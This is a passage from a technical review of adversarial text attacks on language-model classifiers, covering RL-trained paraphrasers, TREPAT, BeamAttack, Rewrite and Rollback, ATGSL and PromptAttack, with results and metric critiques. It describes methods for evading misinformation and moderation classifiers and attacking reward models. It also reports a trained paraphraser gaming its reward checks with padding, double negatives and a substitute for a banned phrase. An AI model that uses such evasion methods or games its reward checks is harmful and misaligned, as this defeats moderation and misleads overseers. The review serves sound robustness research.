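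The figure of 48 queries also excludes queries made during training. After each pass through the film reviews, the paraphraser writes 48 rewrites of every training and validation text, in addition to the one rewrite per text that it learns from. That is about 163,000 rewrites per pass, most of which presumably need a query, and training could last for 100 passes.

A third task, TREC, tests whether the result extends beyond sentiment. The dataset groups questions into six classes by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person or a place. These figures are averages over three training runs.

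| Attack | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| BAE, replacement only | 88.5% (32 queries) | 89.3% (30) |
| Strongest search | 91.2% (150) | 94.1% (130) |
| Paraphraser before training | 42.2% (48) | 47.4% (48) |
| Trained paraphraser | 95.8% (48) | 97.9% (48) |

The trained paraphraser narrowly came first, but BAE needed fewer queries. TREC questions are so easy to attack that the task doesn't separate the methods well. They are also easy to turn into questions of another class. The strongest search changed "How can I get some free technical information" to "When can I get some free technical information", and the victim's new prediction, "number", is correct because that class includes dates. The paraphraser changed "Where does one find Rider College?" to "How does one find Rider College?", which arguably no longer asks for a place, though the victim's new prediction, "abbreviation", is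 wrong either way. Roth and colleagues have no human ratings for this task.

### Decoding methods and random seeds

A decoding method turns a language model's word probabilities into sentences. Roth and colleagues tried four. Sampling picks words at random according to their probabilities, and beam search looks for the most probable sentences overall. The other two are versions of diverse beam search, which divides the beams into groups and penalizes similarity between groups. One used 6 groups (low diversity) and the other used 48 (high diversity). They also trained the paraphraser at two temperatures, and the higher one produced more varied rewrites during training. The table shows success rates on film reviews.

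| Decoding method | Before training | Trained at 0.85 | Trained at 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 30.6% | 41.8% | 46.8% |
| Beam search | 14.5% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Low-diversity beam search | 20.6% | 43.2% | 57.7% |
| High-diversity beam search | 24.5% | 66.0% | 37.3% |

Before training, the paraphraser did worse than all nine searches with every decoding method. The trained version's advantage over word replacement therefore came from training against the victim, not from rewriting whole sentences alone.

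Beam search was the worst decoding method before training and the best after it. An untrained paraphraser's most probable outputs are near-copies of the original, which rarely change a prediction. Training makes successful rewrites the most probable outputs, so beam search returns many of them. These rewrites tend to differ by only a word or two, so the 19.6 successes per review are much less varied than the number suggests.

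To measure variety, Roth and colleagues grouped each input's successful rewrites by their embeddings and counted the groups. Low-diversity beam search produced the most groups and sampling the fewest. High-diversity beam search produced fewer groups than low-diversity beam search, probably because many of its outputs were degenerate and ended up in the same group. High-diversity beam search also had the highest perplexity, while the other three methods were about equally fluent. Sampling became less varied as training went on, which suggests the paraphraser was concentrating on a few words. Roth and colleagues judge low-diversity beam search the best compromise, even though its success rate on film reviews was at most 57.7%.

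Results also varied a great deal with the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. For film reviews and financial news, every figure for the trained paraphraser comes from the best of three runs, which the team chose by validation performance. Some runs failed to train properly, so the analysis of fluency and variety covers only the best two for each decoding method. An attacker could also train several times and keep the best result, but would have to spend compute on the failed runs.

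### Human ratings

Three people who co-wrote the paper checked whether rewrites of 41 financial sentences kept their original labels, without knowing which method had produced each rewrite. By majority vote, 59% of the trained paraphraser's successful examples kept the original label, compared with 50% for the strongest search-based attack. All of the untrained paraphraser's successful examples kept the label, but there were far fewer of them.

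With only 41 originals, chance could easily explain the nine-point gap. Also, the ratings are for the paraphraser with low-diversity beam search, while its 88.1% success rate comes from ordinary beam search. Low-diversity beam search succeeded on up to 79.9% of financial sentences. Multiplying this by 59% gives a valid attack on roughly 47% of inputs, compared with 46% for the strongest search-based attack (91.2% × 50%). By this rough measure, the two are about equally effective, although the paraphraser uses far fewer queries at test time.

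The outputs show how paraphrasing can change a text's true label. One original said that a company would cut up to ten jobs, which counts as negative news in this dataset. Before training, the paraphraser wrote versions such as "the company will cut up to ten jobs". After training, it wrote "The company will benefit from reducing ten jobs". An investor could reasonably call that positive, so a victim classifier that labelled it positive would be right. The entailment check can miss this change because a company may cut jobs and benefit from doing so.

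### Learned exploits

The untrained paraphraser had a perfect score, so attack training caused the label changes. This training rewards any paraphrase that lowers the victim's confidence and passes the checks, so the paraphraser also learned to exploit weaknesses in the checks.

Roth and colleagues list many such tricks, using the review that said a film "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye" as an example. Some versions said that the film did hit the bull's-eye, and others stopped before the complaint. Another used a double negative, "fails to fail to hit". Others kept the whole review but added "and and and and and and" or two copies of a phone number, and others translated a few words into French.

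The researchers had to adjust the reward repeatedly early on. They added the length limit after the paraphraser produced very short sentences, and the ban on contrasting phrases after it began to soften reviews with "nonetheless". They relied on the existing checks to catch the other tricks. The length limit doesn't stop the padding, since the six extra words add 24 characters and the phone numbers add 26, so only the grammaticality and similarity checks can catch these additions.

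The final paraphraser seems to have learned to get around the ban on contrasting phrases. When it attacked a review complaining of "unlikable characters", it repeatedly added "but there is something" to the end of its candidates. The phrase hints at a redeeming quality, much as "nonetheless" does.

Such phrases recur across many inputs, probably because training updates one set of weights for all texts and so rewards a phrase that works on many of them far more often than a paraphrase that suits a single sentence. Roth and colleagues call this less desirable than rewrites tailored to each original. The repetition also makes the attack easier to defend against, because a filter could look for the phrases.

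### TPRL: requiring implication in both directions

Kassem and Saad developed a similar attack, TPRL (targeted paraphrasing via RL), but their goal was to generate examples that would improve a classifier when added to its training data. They therefore mainly measured accuracy after retraining rather than attack success.

TPRL starts from FLAN-T5, a later version of T5. To teach it to paraphrase, Kassem and Saad collected 560,550 pairs of paraphrases and discarded those that shared too many words, kept them in much the same order, or differed too much in meaning. About 96,000 pairs remained. Reinforcement learning then trained the paraphraser against a victim, with the reward

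r = 0.5 · [1 − F_y(x′)] + 0.5 · M(x, x′),

where M is the average of two probabilities from an entailment model: that x implies x′, and that x′ implies x. A penalty for drifting from the original paraphraser applies here too, with a weight of 0.2.

The two-way test helps because embeddings can rate "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" as very similar, although neither implies the other. It is also stricter than checking for contradiction. If a rewrite drops a review's complaint, the original may still imply the rewrite, but the rewrite no longer implies the original.

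But because the reward is a sum, a rewrite that loses some of the meaning can still score well if it lowers the victim's confidence enough. Suppose a shortened review follows from the original but doesn't imply it, so that M is about 0.5, and the victim's confidence falls to 10%. Its reward is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. A faithful paraphrase with M = 0.95 that leaves the confidence at 95% gets only 0.025 + 0.475 = 0.50. A final filter removes examples with M below 0.5, but the shortened review could narrowly pass. Kassem and Saad list the single combined reward as a limitation and suggest trying multi-objective reinforcement learning, which could optimize both goals at once.

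TPRL can change sentences thoroughly. It turned "william shatner as a pompous professor is the sole bright spot" into "the only bright spot of the movie is william shatner in a pompous professor". The sentiment is the same, though "in" should be "as".

In the human evaluation, three raters judged each of 100 adversarial film reviews. By majority vote, 72% of TPRL's 36 examples were valid, compared with 51.5% of SCPN's 33 and 32.2% of StyleAdv's 31. Even with samples this small, TPRL's lead over StyleAdv is fairly convincing, but its lead over SCPN is less so. Qi and colleagues had found StyleAdv slightly ahead of SCPN in their own ratings.

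It is also unclear what the raters judged. Kassem and Saad say raters judged whether the sentiment matched the original, but under the instructions they print, raters judge whether two sentences have the same meaning, "fully or partially". A rewrite could share part of the original's meaning and still have a different sentiment.

TPRL's rewrites scored about 90% on M, compared with about 80% for SCPN and 58% for StyleAdv. This is weaker evidence than the ratings, because TPRL's training directly rewards a high M. The three methods scored nearly the same on ordinary embedding similarity.

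### Accuracy after retraining

Kassem and Saad added the rewrites to the training data and trained new classifiers from scratch. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on two-label classification of unaltered film reviews.

| Classifier | Original data | With SCPN | With StyleAdv | With TPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 90.9% | 89.7% | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| BERT-large | 91.4% | 90.7% | 90.2% | 92.6% |
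| RoBERTa-base | 94.3% | 92.3% | 91.8% | 94.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.7% | 49.9% | 49.9% | 94.7% |
| DeBERTa-large | 94.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 95.8% |

They also tested finer sentiment labels, news topics, hate speech and offensive tweets. Across all five tasks, TPRL raised accuracy in 19 of 23 comparisons, SCPN in 3 of 23 and StyleAdv in 1 of 22. This pattern fits the human ratings, since adding mislabeled examples should harm a classifier.

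The gains are small, though. On the film reviews, TPRL added 0.3 to 1.2 points where it helped, and Kassem and Saad used the same random seed throughout, so it is hard to tell how much of this is noise. The two results of 49.9% also exaggerate TPRL's advantage. A classifier that gives every review the same label would get that score, which suggests that the training failed altogether.

The retrained classifiers also did a little better on new TPRL rewrites. BERT-base's accuracy rose from 34.8% to 42.3%, and the five classifiers gained about 8 points on average. Retraining on StyleAdv's examples raised accuracy on new StyleAdv examples by about 21 points on average, but if two thirds of those examples are invalid, part of this gain comes from learning wrong labels.

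Retraining on rewrites made to fool one classifier often helped another. DeBERTa reached 96.2% on film reviews after retraining on rewrites made to fool BERT-large, slightly more than with rewrites made to fool DeBERTa itself. Kassem and Saad conclude that the paraphraser learns a largely universal attack, but they measured whether retraining on the rewrites helps other classifiers, not whether the rewrites fool them. Good paraphrases might help any classifier simply as extra training data.

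The untargeted paraphraser, which had no attack training, is the natural control. It raised accuracy in 4 of 12 comparisons, lowered it in 4 and left it unchanged in 4, so attack training seems to help. But its rewrites of the two-label film reviews failed the filter on M, so there is no control for the task where the transfer results look best. Some transfers also failed. For example, RoBERTa-large's accuracy on offensive tweets fell from 85.9% to 72.1% after retraining on rewrites made for BERT-base.

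Later studies differ on how well retraining on paraphrases works. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) reports consistent gains for classifiers that detect AI-written text, but little further benefit from paraphrasing the training examples twice. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports weak and inconsistent effects on models that score texts, and some of these models became easier to fool with other attacks. The detection study trained and tested on paraphrases, while the scoring study also tested word swaps and inserted content. Retraining may therefore protect mainly against the kind of rewrite used in training.

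### Later attacks with trained generators

Reinforcement learning is necessary if the attacker sees only confidence scores. With white-box access, the gradient can pass through the victim to the paraphraser, as in the attack by Ren and colleagues. In *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) trained a multilingual version of T5 this way to attack classifiers of reviews and tweets in up to five languages. One term in the training objective keeps the rewrite in the original's language, and another penalizes batches of rewrites that are too alike. Longer training made the attack stronger but the text worse, so they ended training when a combined score of the two stopped improving. This attack was also limited to 32 tokens.

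*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) attacks reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. Its generator learns to write answers that the target model scores highly and a second model scores poorly. Human judges confirmed 79% to 100% of the attacks on three leading reward models, compared with 13% to 20% for TextFooler. The comparison favours the generator, because a successful attack requires a bad answer, and TextFooler's synonym swaps seldom turn a good answer into a bad one.

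The exploits are cruder than the T5 paraphraser's. One reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the question, another to answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Unlike TPRL's rewrites, these attacks transferred weakly or not at all between models. Bukharin and colleagues retrained reward models on about 1,000 of the examples per round, and after two rounds the attack no longer worked. Chatbots trained with these reward models did worse when the researchers added more examples, and they suspect this is because the examples are too alike.

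In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with eight billion parameters to rewrite English texts so that translation systems would make more mistakes. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several rewrites of the same text, so it needs no separately stored baseline. The reward is a weighted sum of scores for translation difficulty, length, similarity and grammar. An early version gave more reward the closer a rewrite was to the original, but the model then made only minimal edits and collapsed sooner, so Zogaj and colleagues switched to a fixed bonus for any similarity above 0.7.

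The model still collapsed when they trained it for too long. After 3,500 steps, its output contained the phrase "high high" 1,965 times, so they used the version from step 2,000. That version's rewrites lowered human ratings of translation quality from 56.5 to 41.3 out of 100. Human raters also found the rewrites less natural than the originals (60.0 versus 67.1), although a language model judge had scored them as more natural. A reward or stopping rule based on such a judge could miss this decline in naturalness.

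The most recent attack, *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also uses reinforcement learning, but to train a small part of BERT to propose word replacements that lower the victim's confidence. At test time, it ranks the words by the effect of deleting each one, as TextFooler does, and tries the proposals one by one. The table shows the accuracy of BERT entailment classifiers after the attack, with the number of queries in brackets.

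| Dataset | TextFooler | Same attack, untrained | Trained attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 4.0% (60) | 5.7% (18) | 2.0% (13) |
| MNLI, matched | 9.6% (78) | 3.0% (14) | 0.9% (15) |
| MNLI, mismatched | 8.3% (86) | 2.1% (32) | 0.8% (16) |

On both MNLI datasets, the untrained attack already beat TextFooler by a wide margin, so most of the improvement there didn't come from training. Nearly all of the T5 paraphraser's improvement, however, came from training.

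The untrained attack's lead may come largely from looser checks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't constrain grammar, and in these experiments they gave similarity of meaning no weight in the reward. In one of their examples, the attack replaced the full stop after "people" with the letter g. None of the several reward designs they tried was consistently best. Like Roth and colleagues, they didn't count training queries. They report no human ratings, so the attack's validity is unknown.

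## TREPAT: searching over rewrites proposed by a language model

TREPAT uses a general-purpose language model to suggest ways to rephrase a text, and a search to decide which parts of the suggestions to use. It needs no training queries to the victim, whereas the T5 paraphraser needs many thousands before it can attack efficiently. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, designed TREPAT for attackers who can submit only a few dozen texts, such as users of a social media platform with automatic moderation. But the attack needs the victim's confidence scores, which a real platform would rarely show its users.

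### From rephrasings to edits

TREPAT first splits the text into fragments at line breaks and the ends of sentences. It also splits at commas, colons, dashes and quotation marks if the resulting pieces have at least 60 characters. In early tests, small language models often left out important parts of long sentences, while very short fragments gave them too little context.

The language model then writes five rephrasings of each fragment. Przybyła and colleagues tried six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and none was best on every task. They chose OLMo, which has 7 billion parameters, for its openness. The most effective of six prompts was an instruction to make news and encyclopedia text less formal and tweets more formal.

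In the paper's example, the original sentence is "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent." A model rephrased it as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease." TREPAT compares the two versions with the Wagner–Fischer algorithm, which finds the smallest number of additions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into another. It then joins neighbouring operations together, which gives three edits:

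- "rise of" becomes "surge in"
- "is resulting in" becomes "has caused"
- "discontent" becomes "unease"

TREPAT can apply one or more of the three edits, so there are 2³ − 1 = 7 variants of the sentence, including the language model's own rewrite. The second edit replaces three words with two, which an attack that swaps single words can't do.

Even ten edits can be combined into 1,023 variants, so TREPAT uses a beam search that keeps the five best and adds one edit at a time until the predicted label changes. If it runs out of edits, it prompts the language model to rephrase the best variant so far.

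TREPAT takes rephrasings apart because they usually change more than they need to, since a single different word can be enough to fool a classifier. But edits from the same rephrasing may depend on each other. TREPAT discards edits that only add or only delete words, because they often come from the model moving a phrase, and applying only half of the move would lose or duplicate that phrase. It also discards edits that change more than two thirds of a fragment or one third of the whole text. Some bad combinations still get through, such as "the guardian quickly – and very quietly – it revised its initial certainty", where the "it" probably comes from a rephrasing with a different structure.

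A simpler version of TREPAT skips this step and submits the rephrasings whole.

### The BODEGA benchmark

Przybyła and colleagues tested both versions on BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers introduced in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*. It has four tasks: recognizing propaganda in single sentences, checking claims against evidence from Wikipedia, detecting rumours in Twitter threads, and telling articles from hyperpartisan news sites apart from other news. Each task has about 400 texts to attack. The score for each text is

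BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity.

Confusion is 1 if the predicted label changes and 0 otherwise. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to judge how close two sentences are in meaning. Character similarity is 1 − d/n, where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one text into the other and n is the length of the longer text. The benchmark multiplies the three scores for each text and averages the results over all texts, so a failed attack counts as 0.

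Unlike an attack success rate, the BODEGA score needs no similarity threshold. But because character similarity is one of the factors multiplied together, a thorough paraphrase lowers the score even if it preserves the meaning exactly, while changing a single digit has almost no effect on that factor.

In one example from the fact-checking task, BERT-Attack changed the claim that the film *The Disaster Artist* "is 8 years old" to "is 1 years old", which gives a misleadingly high character similarity of about 0.99. According to the evidence, the film premiered in March 2017, and the dataset dates from 2018. The original claim was therefore false and the new one roughly true, so the true label changed. Only the BLEURT part of the score could reflect this change.

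In TREPAT's tests, the confusion score also includes rewrites that correct a wrong prediction by the victim classifier, so it differs slightly from the attack success rate.

### Results with 50 queries

Przybyła and colleagues allowed 50 queries per text, because they estimate that social media platforms accept 10 to 100 posts per user per day. The table shows the share of BERT's predictions that each attack changed, with the BODEGA score in brackets.

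| Task | Average length | BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack, random word order | TREPAT, whole rephrasings | TREPAT, separate edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 words | 34.6% (0.23) | 34.6% (0.23) | 56.3% (0.16) | 38.7% (0.23) |
| Fact-checking | 41 words | 30.9% (0.23) | 16.8% (0.12) | 64.4% (0.38) | 44.4% (0.33) |
| Rumours | 320 words | 5.3% (0.03) | 6.3% (0.03) | 17.1% (0.10) | 14.2% (0.12) |
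| News articles | 709 words | 0% (0) | 11.0% (0.07) | 30.0% (0.26) | 18.5% (0.17) |

On propaganda sentences, BERT-Attack and the full version of TREPAT had the same score. On news articles, whole rephrasings changed 30% of the predictions and BERT-Attack changed none.

BERT-Attack's 0% is a result of the query limit, because on a long article it uses up all 50 queries ranking the words. The version with a random word order skips this step and changed 11% of the predictions. Against a classifier built on Google's Gemma with 2 billion parameters, the random-order version changed 27.8% of the predictions on news articles, more than TREPAT with whole rephrasings (22.5%) or separate edits (15.0%). Its rewrites were less similar in meaning (0.67, compared with 0.91 for whole rephrasings), so TREPAT still had a slightly higher BODEGA score (0.20 versus 0.19). A good part of the gap between 30%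 and 0% therefore comes from how BERT-Attack uses its queries rather than from any advantage of language-model rephrasings.

On propaganda sentences, TREPAT changed 56.3% of predictions with whole rephrasings and 38.7% with separate edits, but the separate edits raised semantic similarity from 0.54 to 0.71 and character similarity from 0.46 to 0.82. On news articles, whole rephrasings already had a semantic similarity of 0.90, because rephrasing a fragment or two hardly alters a long article. Separate edits raised it only to 0.94 and changed far fewer predictions. Whole rephrasings are therefore the better choice for long texts, at least by this score.

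One of the two versions had the highest score, or tied for it, in 15 of the 16 combinations of four victims and four tasks. BERT-Attack scored slightly higher in the other, propaganda detection by a 7-billion-parameter Gemma classifier. The Gemma classifiers weren't consistently harder to fool than BERT, but they are small and old by current standards.

### Which rewrites people preferred

Two linguists compared TREPAT's rewrites with those of the best competing attack on the same text, usually one of the two versions of BERT-Attack. They didn't know which attack had produced each rewrite. The table shows how often they preferred TREPAT's, excluding pairs where they had no preference.

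| | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the sample | 165 | 100 | 41 | 44 |
| Keeps the meaning better | 63.6% | 65.8% | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| Reads more naturally | 52.5% | 40.5% | 51.5% | 59.4% |

TREPAT did better on meaning in every task. The results for naturalness are much less clear. When both linguists rated a pair and each had a preference, they agreed 63% of the time on naturalness and 75% on meaning, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

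In fact-checking, the competing attacks produce more natural text than TREPAT, whose language model tends to repeat itself, as in "hannah and her sisters is an american 1986 american movie". BERT-Attack changed only the year in the same claim, from 1986 to 1987, and the resulting sentence is fluent but false. Because changing a number or a date is an easy way to produce a fluent sentence, naturalness is a poor measure of an attack's quality on this task.

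TREPAT's rewrites also alter facts. BODEGA allows attacks to change the evidence as well as the claim. For a claim that Colin Kaepernick plays for the San Francisco 49ers, one rewrite removed the team from the evidence, which then no longer supported the claim.

These ratings only compare two rewrites, and both may be bad. The linguists didn't label the texts, so TREPAT's validity is unknown. Przybyła and colleagues also found that language models often replace crude or offensive wording with euphemisms, which is a handicap when the text to be disguised is crude. TREPAT's filters remove most of these replacements.

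### BeamAttack: word edits without a query limit

TREPAT also led with limits of 10 and 100 queries. At 250, BeamAttack, a search over single words, led even though Przybyła and colleagues ran it with its smallest settings. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) tested a more powerful version with no query limit in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*.

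BeamAttack goes through the words in order of importance. At each word, it can use a replacement proposed by RoBERTa (a successor to BERT), delete the word, or leave it alone. Once the search has found several texts, usually ten, that fool the victim, it returns the one with the highest BLEURT similarity to the original. BLEURT is also part of the BODEGA score, so the attack selects its output using one of the measures later used to score it.

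The paper's abstract gives a success rate of over 99%, but its analysis gives 97.2%. BeamAttack changed at least 99% of the predictions in nine of 15 combinations of task and victim. It did worst on rumours, changing 80% of BERT's predictions and 87% of those from a RoBERTa classifier hardened by training on BERT-Attack's examples.

The attacks used from about 500 to 15,500 queries per text. On news articles with BERT as the victim, BeamAttack changed every prediction with an average of 4,328 queries. BERT-Attack changed 96% of the predictions with 648 queries, whereas it had changed none with 50.

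Larger beams bring diminishing returns. In a test on 30 propaganda sentences, increasing the beam width from 20 to 100 raised the average number of queries from 1,334 to 16,500, but raised the BODEGA score only from 0.47 to 0.55. The attack already succeeded on every sentence with a width of 20.

An earlier form of this attack was entered in InCrediblAE, a 2024 competition based on BODEGA. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that six teams attacked three classifiers and that the organizers added a fifth task, on COVID-19 tweets. The organizers also had people judge 100 successful rewrites from each team. These came from attacks on the hardened RoBERTa classifier in the fact-checking task, because small changes in that task can easily alter the true label. One participant and one organizer judged each pair of texts, and another organizer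 settled disagreements.

BeamAttack came last in this evaluation. The judges found that 7% of its rewrites kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. Yet on the same task and victim, Fazla and colleagues report a BODEGA score of 0.82 for BeamAttack, the highest of the four attacks they compare and slightly above the 0.80 of OpenFact, which won the competition. Its rewrites had an average semantic similarity of 0.84. An attack can therefore score this high on automatic measures even when almost all its rewrites are unusable.

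A team called SINAI replaced letters with similar-looking characters, such as "l" with "1". It came last by BODEGA score, but human judges ranked it highly for preserving meaning.

The organizers' *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*, which covers all teams, lists 318 of 680 rewrites as keeping the meaning, 246 as changing it and 116 as making no sense. (The overview describes 600 pairs, not 680.) The judges assessed meaning rather than the true label, so these shares don't measure validity exactly, but a changed fact will often change the label in this task.

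Fazla and colleagues blame two features of BeamAttack. RoBERTa's suggestions, like those in BAE, fit the context but may not match the original word's meaning, and deleting words can break the grammar. In one rewrite, the claim that the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being together" became "stopped being pants". The attack also repeatedly added certain words, including "facts" in 559 cases and "advertisement" in 488. Much like the T5 paraphraser's stock phrases, these words seem to affect the classifiers almost regardless of the surrounding text.

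### Rewrite and Rollback: fluency and similarity as part of the search

TREPAT and BeamAttack both choose among partly changed texts by the victim's confidence alone. An earlier attack, Rewrite and Rollback, also uses fluency and similarity at every step.

TREPAT grew out of RewritingSampler, which *Rewriting Meaningful Sentences via Conditional BERT Sampling* (Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni, 2020) introduced to rewrite whole sentences using a model that only fills in blanks. RewritingSampler hides one or more neighbouring words, uses BERT to estimate which words could fill the gap, and multiplies these probabilities by a second set that favours words close to the original sentence's meaning. It then picks replacements at random according to the combined probabilities, and repeats the process many times. Together, these small replacements can change the sentence's structure. For example,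 "Turkey is put on track for EU membership" became "EU puts Turkey on track for full membership", although no word was replaced with a synonym.

Xu and colleagues trained a separate copy of BERT for each class, using only texts from the other classes. These copies, not the victim's scores, guide the rewriting, so a rewrite of a sports report drifts towards the language of business or world news. With strict limits on similarity and perplexity, the attack reduced a BERT news classifier's accuracy to 76.8%, while TextFooler reduced it to 84.0%. With looser limits, the attack reduced accuracy to 49.3% and TextFooler to 66.7%.

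But this training also makes rewrites more likely to change the text's correct label. One rewrite turned Colgate-Palmolive from a toothpaste maker into a software maker, and the victim classifier changed its prediction from business to technology, which is reasonable. In a film review, a mystery that "becomes simply a monster chase film" turned into one that "becomes quite a monster chase film", which a reader could take as praise. The paper reports no human ratings.

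Rewrite and Rollback, from Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021), in *R&R*, keeps the method of proposing words but uses the victim's scores to decide which proposals to accept. It hides three neighbouring words at a time and fills the gap with two, three or four new ones. It then gives the new sentence x′ a "critique score",

C(x′) = 5 · min(1 − ppl(x′)/ppl(x), 0) + 20 · min(cos(x, x′) − 0.95, 0) + 2 · min(log F_z(x′) − log F_y(x′), 0),

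where ppl is perplexity, cos is the similarity of the two sentences' embeddings, F_y is the victim's confidence in the true label and F_z its confidence in the most probable wrong one. Each term is negative until the sentence meets a goal and 0 afterwards. The goals are a perplexity no higher than the original's, a similarity of at least 0.95, and a wrong prediction. Once the victim is wrong, making it more confident in its mistake earns nothing, so the search can concentrate on the quality of the text.

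The attack accepts every proposal that raises the score. If the score falls, it accepts the proposal with probability exp(C(new) − C(old)), a rule that LBA later adapted for the hard-label setting. Suppose a proposal reduces a two-label victim's confidence in the true label from 80% to 60%, which raises the last term from −2.8 to −0.8. If similarity falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the second term drops by 2.0, so the score falls only slightly and the probability of acceptance is 96%. If similarity falls to 0.75 instead, the probability is 13%.

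Every ten steps, TREPAT takes each sentence that already fools the victim classifier and undoes single-word changes that aren't needed to keep the prediction wrong. These rollbacks can leave grammatical errors, but later rewriting may repair them. Without rollbacks, fewer attacks succeeded at high similarity to the original text.

The table shows success rates against BERT when a rewrite must have a similarity of at least 0.95 to the original text. CLARE is another attack based on a language model, but it hides one word at a time.

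| Task | TextFooler | CLARE | Rewrite and Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 16.8% | 28.8% | 54.1% |
| Film reviews | 26.0% | 48.4% | 63.4% |
| Question types | 1.8% | 2.5% | 10.8% |
| Hate speech | 30.6% | 31.0% | 55.3% |
| Fake news | 29.9% | 48.9% | 57.0% |

This threshold suits Rewrite and Rollback, whose critique score has a target of 0.95, as measured by the same sentence encoder. But Rewrite and Rollback also led at most of the lower thresholds that Xu and colleagues tried, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain its whole advantage.

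Crowd workers rated whether 100 rewrites per attack still belonged to the original class, with 1 for yes, 0.5 for unsure and 0 for no. On news topics, Rewrite and Rollback averaged 0.99, CLARE 0.93 and TextFooler 0.90. On film reviews, TextFooler averaged 0.92, Rewrite and Rollback 0.85 and CLARE 0.74. On hate speech, CLARE scored highest with 0.81, followed by Rewrite and Rollback with 0.76. Attacks with better fluency and similarity scores therefore didn't always preserve the original class better.

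The attack can also use 10,000 queries per text, not counting rollbacks, because it rewrites 50 copies of the text in parallel for up to 200 steps and the victim classifier must score each proposal. Xu and colleagues report only the running time, which was 15.8 seconds per film review, compared with 14.4 for CLARE and 0.45 for TextFooler.

A simple defence, removing words that made a text unusually improbable under a language model, reduced TREPAT's success rate on news topics from 54.1% to 22.3%. TextFooler's success rate fell further, to 6.2%.

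### ATGSL: training a generator on the results of a search

Rewrite and Rollback starts from scratch with each text, while ATGSL uses the results of earlier searches to train a model that proposes better words. *Adversarial Text Generation by Search and Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023, a different team from the one behind BERT-Attack) describes three versions of ATGSL.

The first is a search by simulated annealing, a method that accepts some bad moves early on and fewer later. It takes synonyms from WordNet and HowNet, replaces words at random positions, and tries to minimize

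s(x′) = F_y(x′) + 0.01 · (number of changed words) + 0.1 · (1 − similarity).

If a change raises s by Δ, the search accepts it with probability exp(−Δ/T). The temperature T starts at 0.1 and can fall to 0.01. The search accepts an increase of 0.05 with probability 61% at the start and less than 1% at the lowest temperature. The weights strongly favour fooling the victim, since a 0.1 drop in similarity affects s no more than a one-percentage-point change in the victim's confidence.

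For the second version, Li and colleagues ran this search on 5,000 texts from each dataset until they had 40,000 successful examples. They replaced the changed words with blanks and trained BERT to fill them in as the search had done, with the original sentence as context. The trained generator only fills in words and doesn't write whole sentences. It proposes two words for each of several positions at once. The attack then keeps the ten combinations most similar to the original and chooses the one that works best against the victim classifier.

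The third version combines the two. When the search seems stuck, the generator supplies a new starting point. The table shows results for BERT on short film reviews.

| Version | Success rate | Queries per text | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 94.1% | 72 | 8,785 s |
| Generator without training | 86.3% | 63 | 4,848 s |
| Trained generator | 97.4% | 43 | 4,032 s |
| Search and generator combined | 98.9% | 87 | 8,327 s |

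Training raised the generator's success rate by 11 points and reduced its queries by about a third. But success here requires only a wrong prediction, and the attack may replace up to 20 words in reviews that average 30 words.

Collecting the generator's training data also took queries, about 2.9 million if each of the 40,000 examples took the search's average of 72. The trained generator uses 29 fewer queries per text than the search, so it would need to attack about 100,000 texts to make up for this.

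On the long IMDB reviews, the trained generator did slightly worse than the search (94.3% versus 95.4% against BERT). Li and colleagues suspect that the generator's training examples weren't varied enough.

Human judges found that 93% of the trained generator's film reviews kept their original label, compared with 90% for the search and 74% for BERT-Attack. For entailment, the figures were 86%, 89% and 71%. These rates are high for attacks that succeed so often, but the rewrites aren't always faithful. In one review, a "french psychological drama" became a "russian psychiatric drama", which misdescribes the film but doesn't change the reviewer's verdict.

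The generator's training may not carry over to other texts. A generator trained on IMDB reviews fooled BERT on 85.4% of the short film reviews, while the untrained generator fooled it on 86.3%. Li and colleagues describe the training as highly transferable between datasets on the basis of the 85.4% result.

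## Language-model agents that rewrite whole claims and messages

Agentic attacks keep each rewrite whole, whereas TREPAT breaks a language model's rephrasings into separate edits and searches for the best combination. If a rewrite doesn't fool the victim classifier, a language model is told this and writes another. The attacks need only the predicted label, so they can target chatbots and online services that don't return confidence scores.

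The models attacked in these experiments are mostly older than the papers. GPT-4o, the best-known of them, came out in May 2024, and the only one that may date from 2025 is a search model from Perplexity. None of the papers has results for a classifier from 2026, so it is unclear how well current models would withstand the same attacks.

### PromptAttack: nine fixed instructions

PromptAttack, an early attack of this kind, asks a language model to write a text that will fool that same model. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind Rewrite and Rollback, introduced it in *An LLM can Fool Itself*. The model receives a text, its correct label and one of nine instructions for changing the text. Three instructions are for changing characters, three for words and three for the whole sentence. The attack tries all nine and keeps the successful rewrite most similar to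 the original, but it doesn't use failed attempts to improve later ones.

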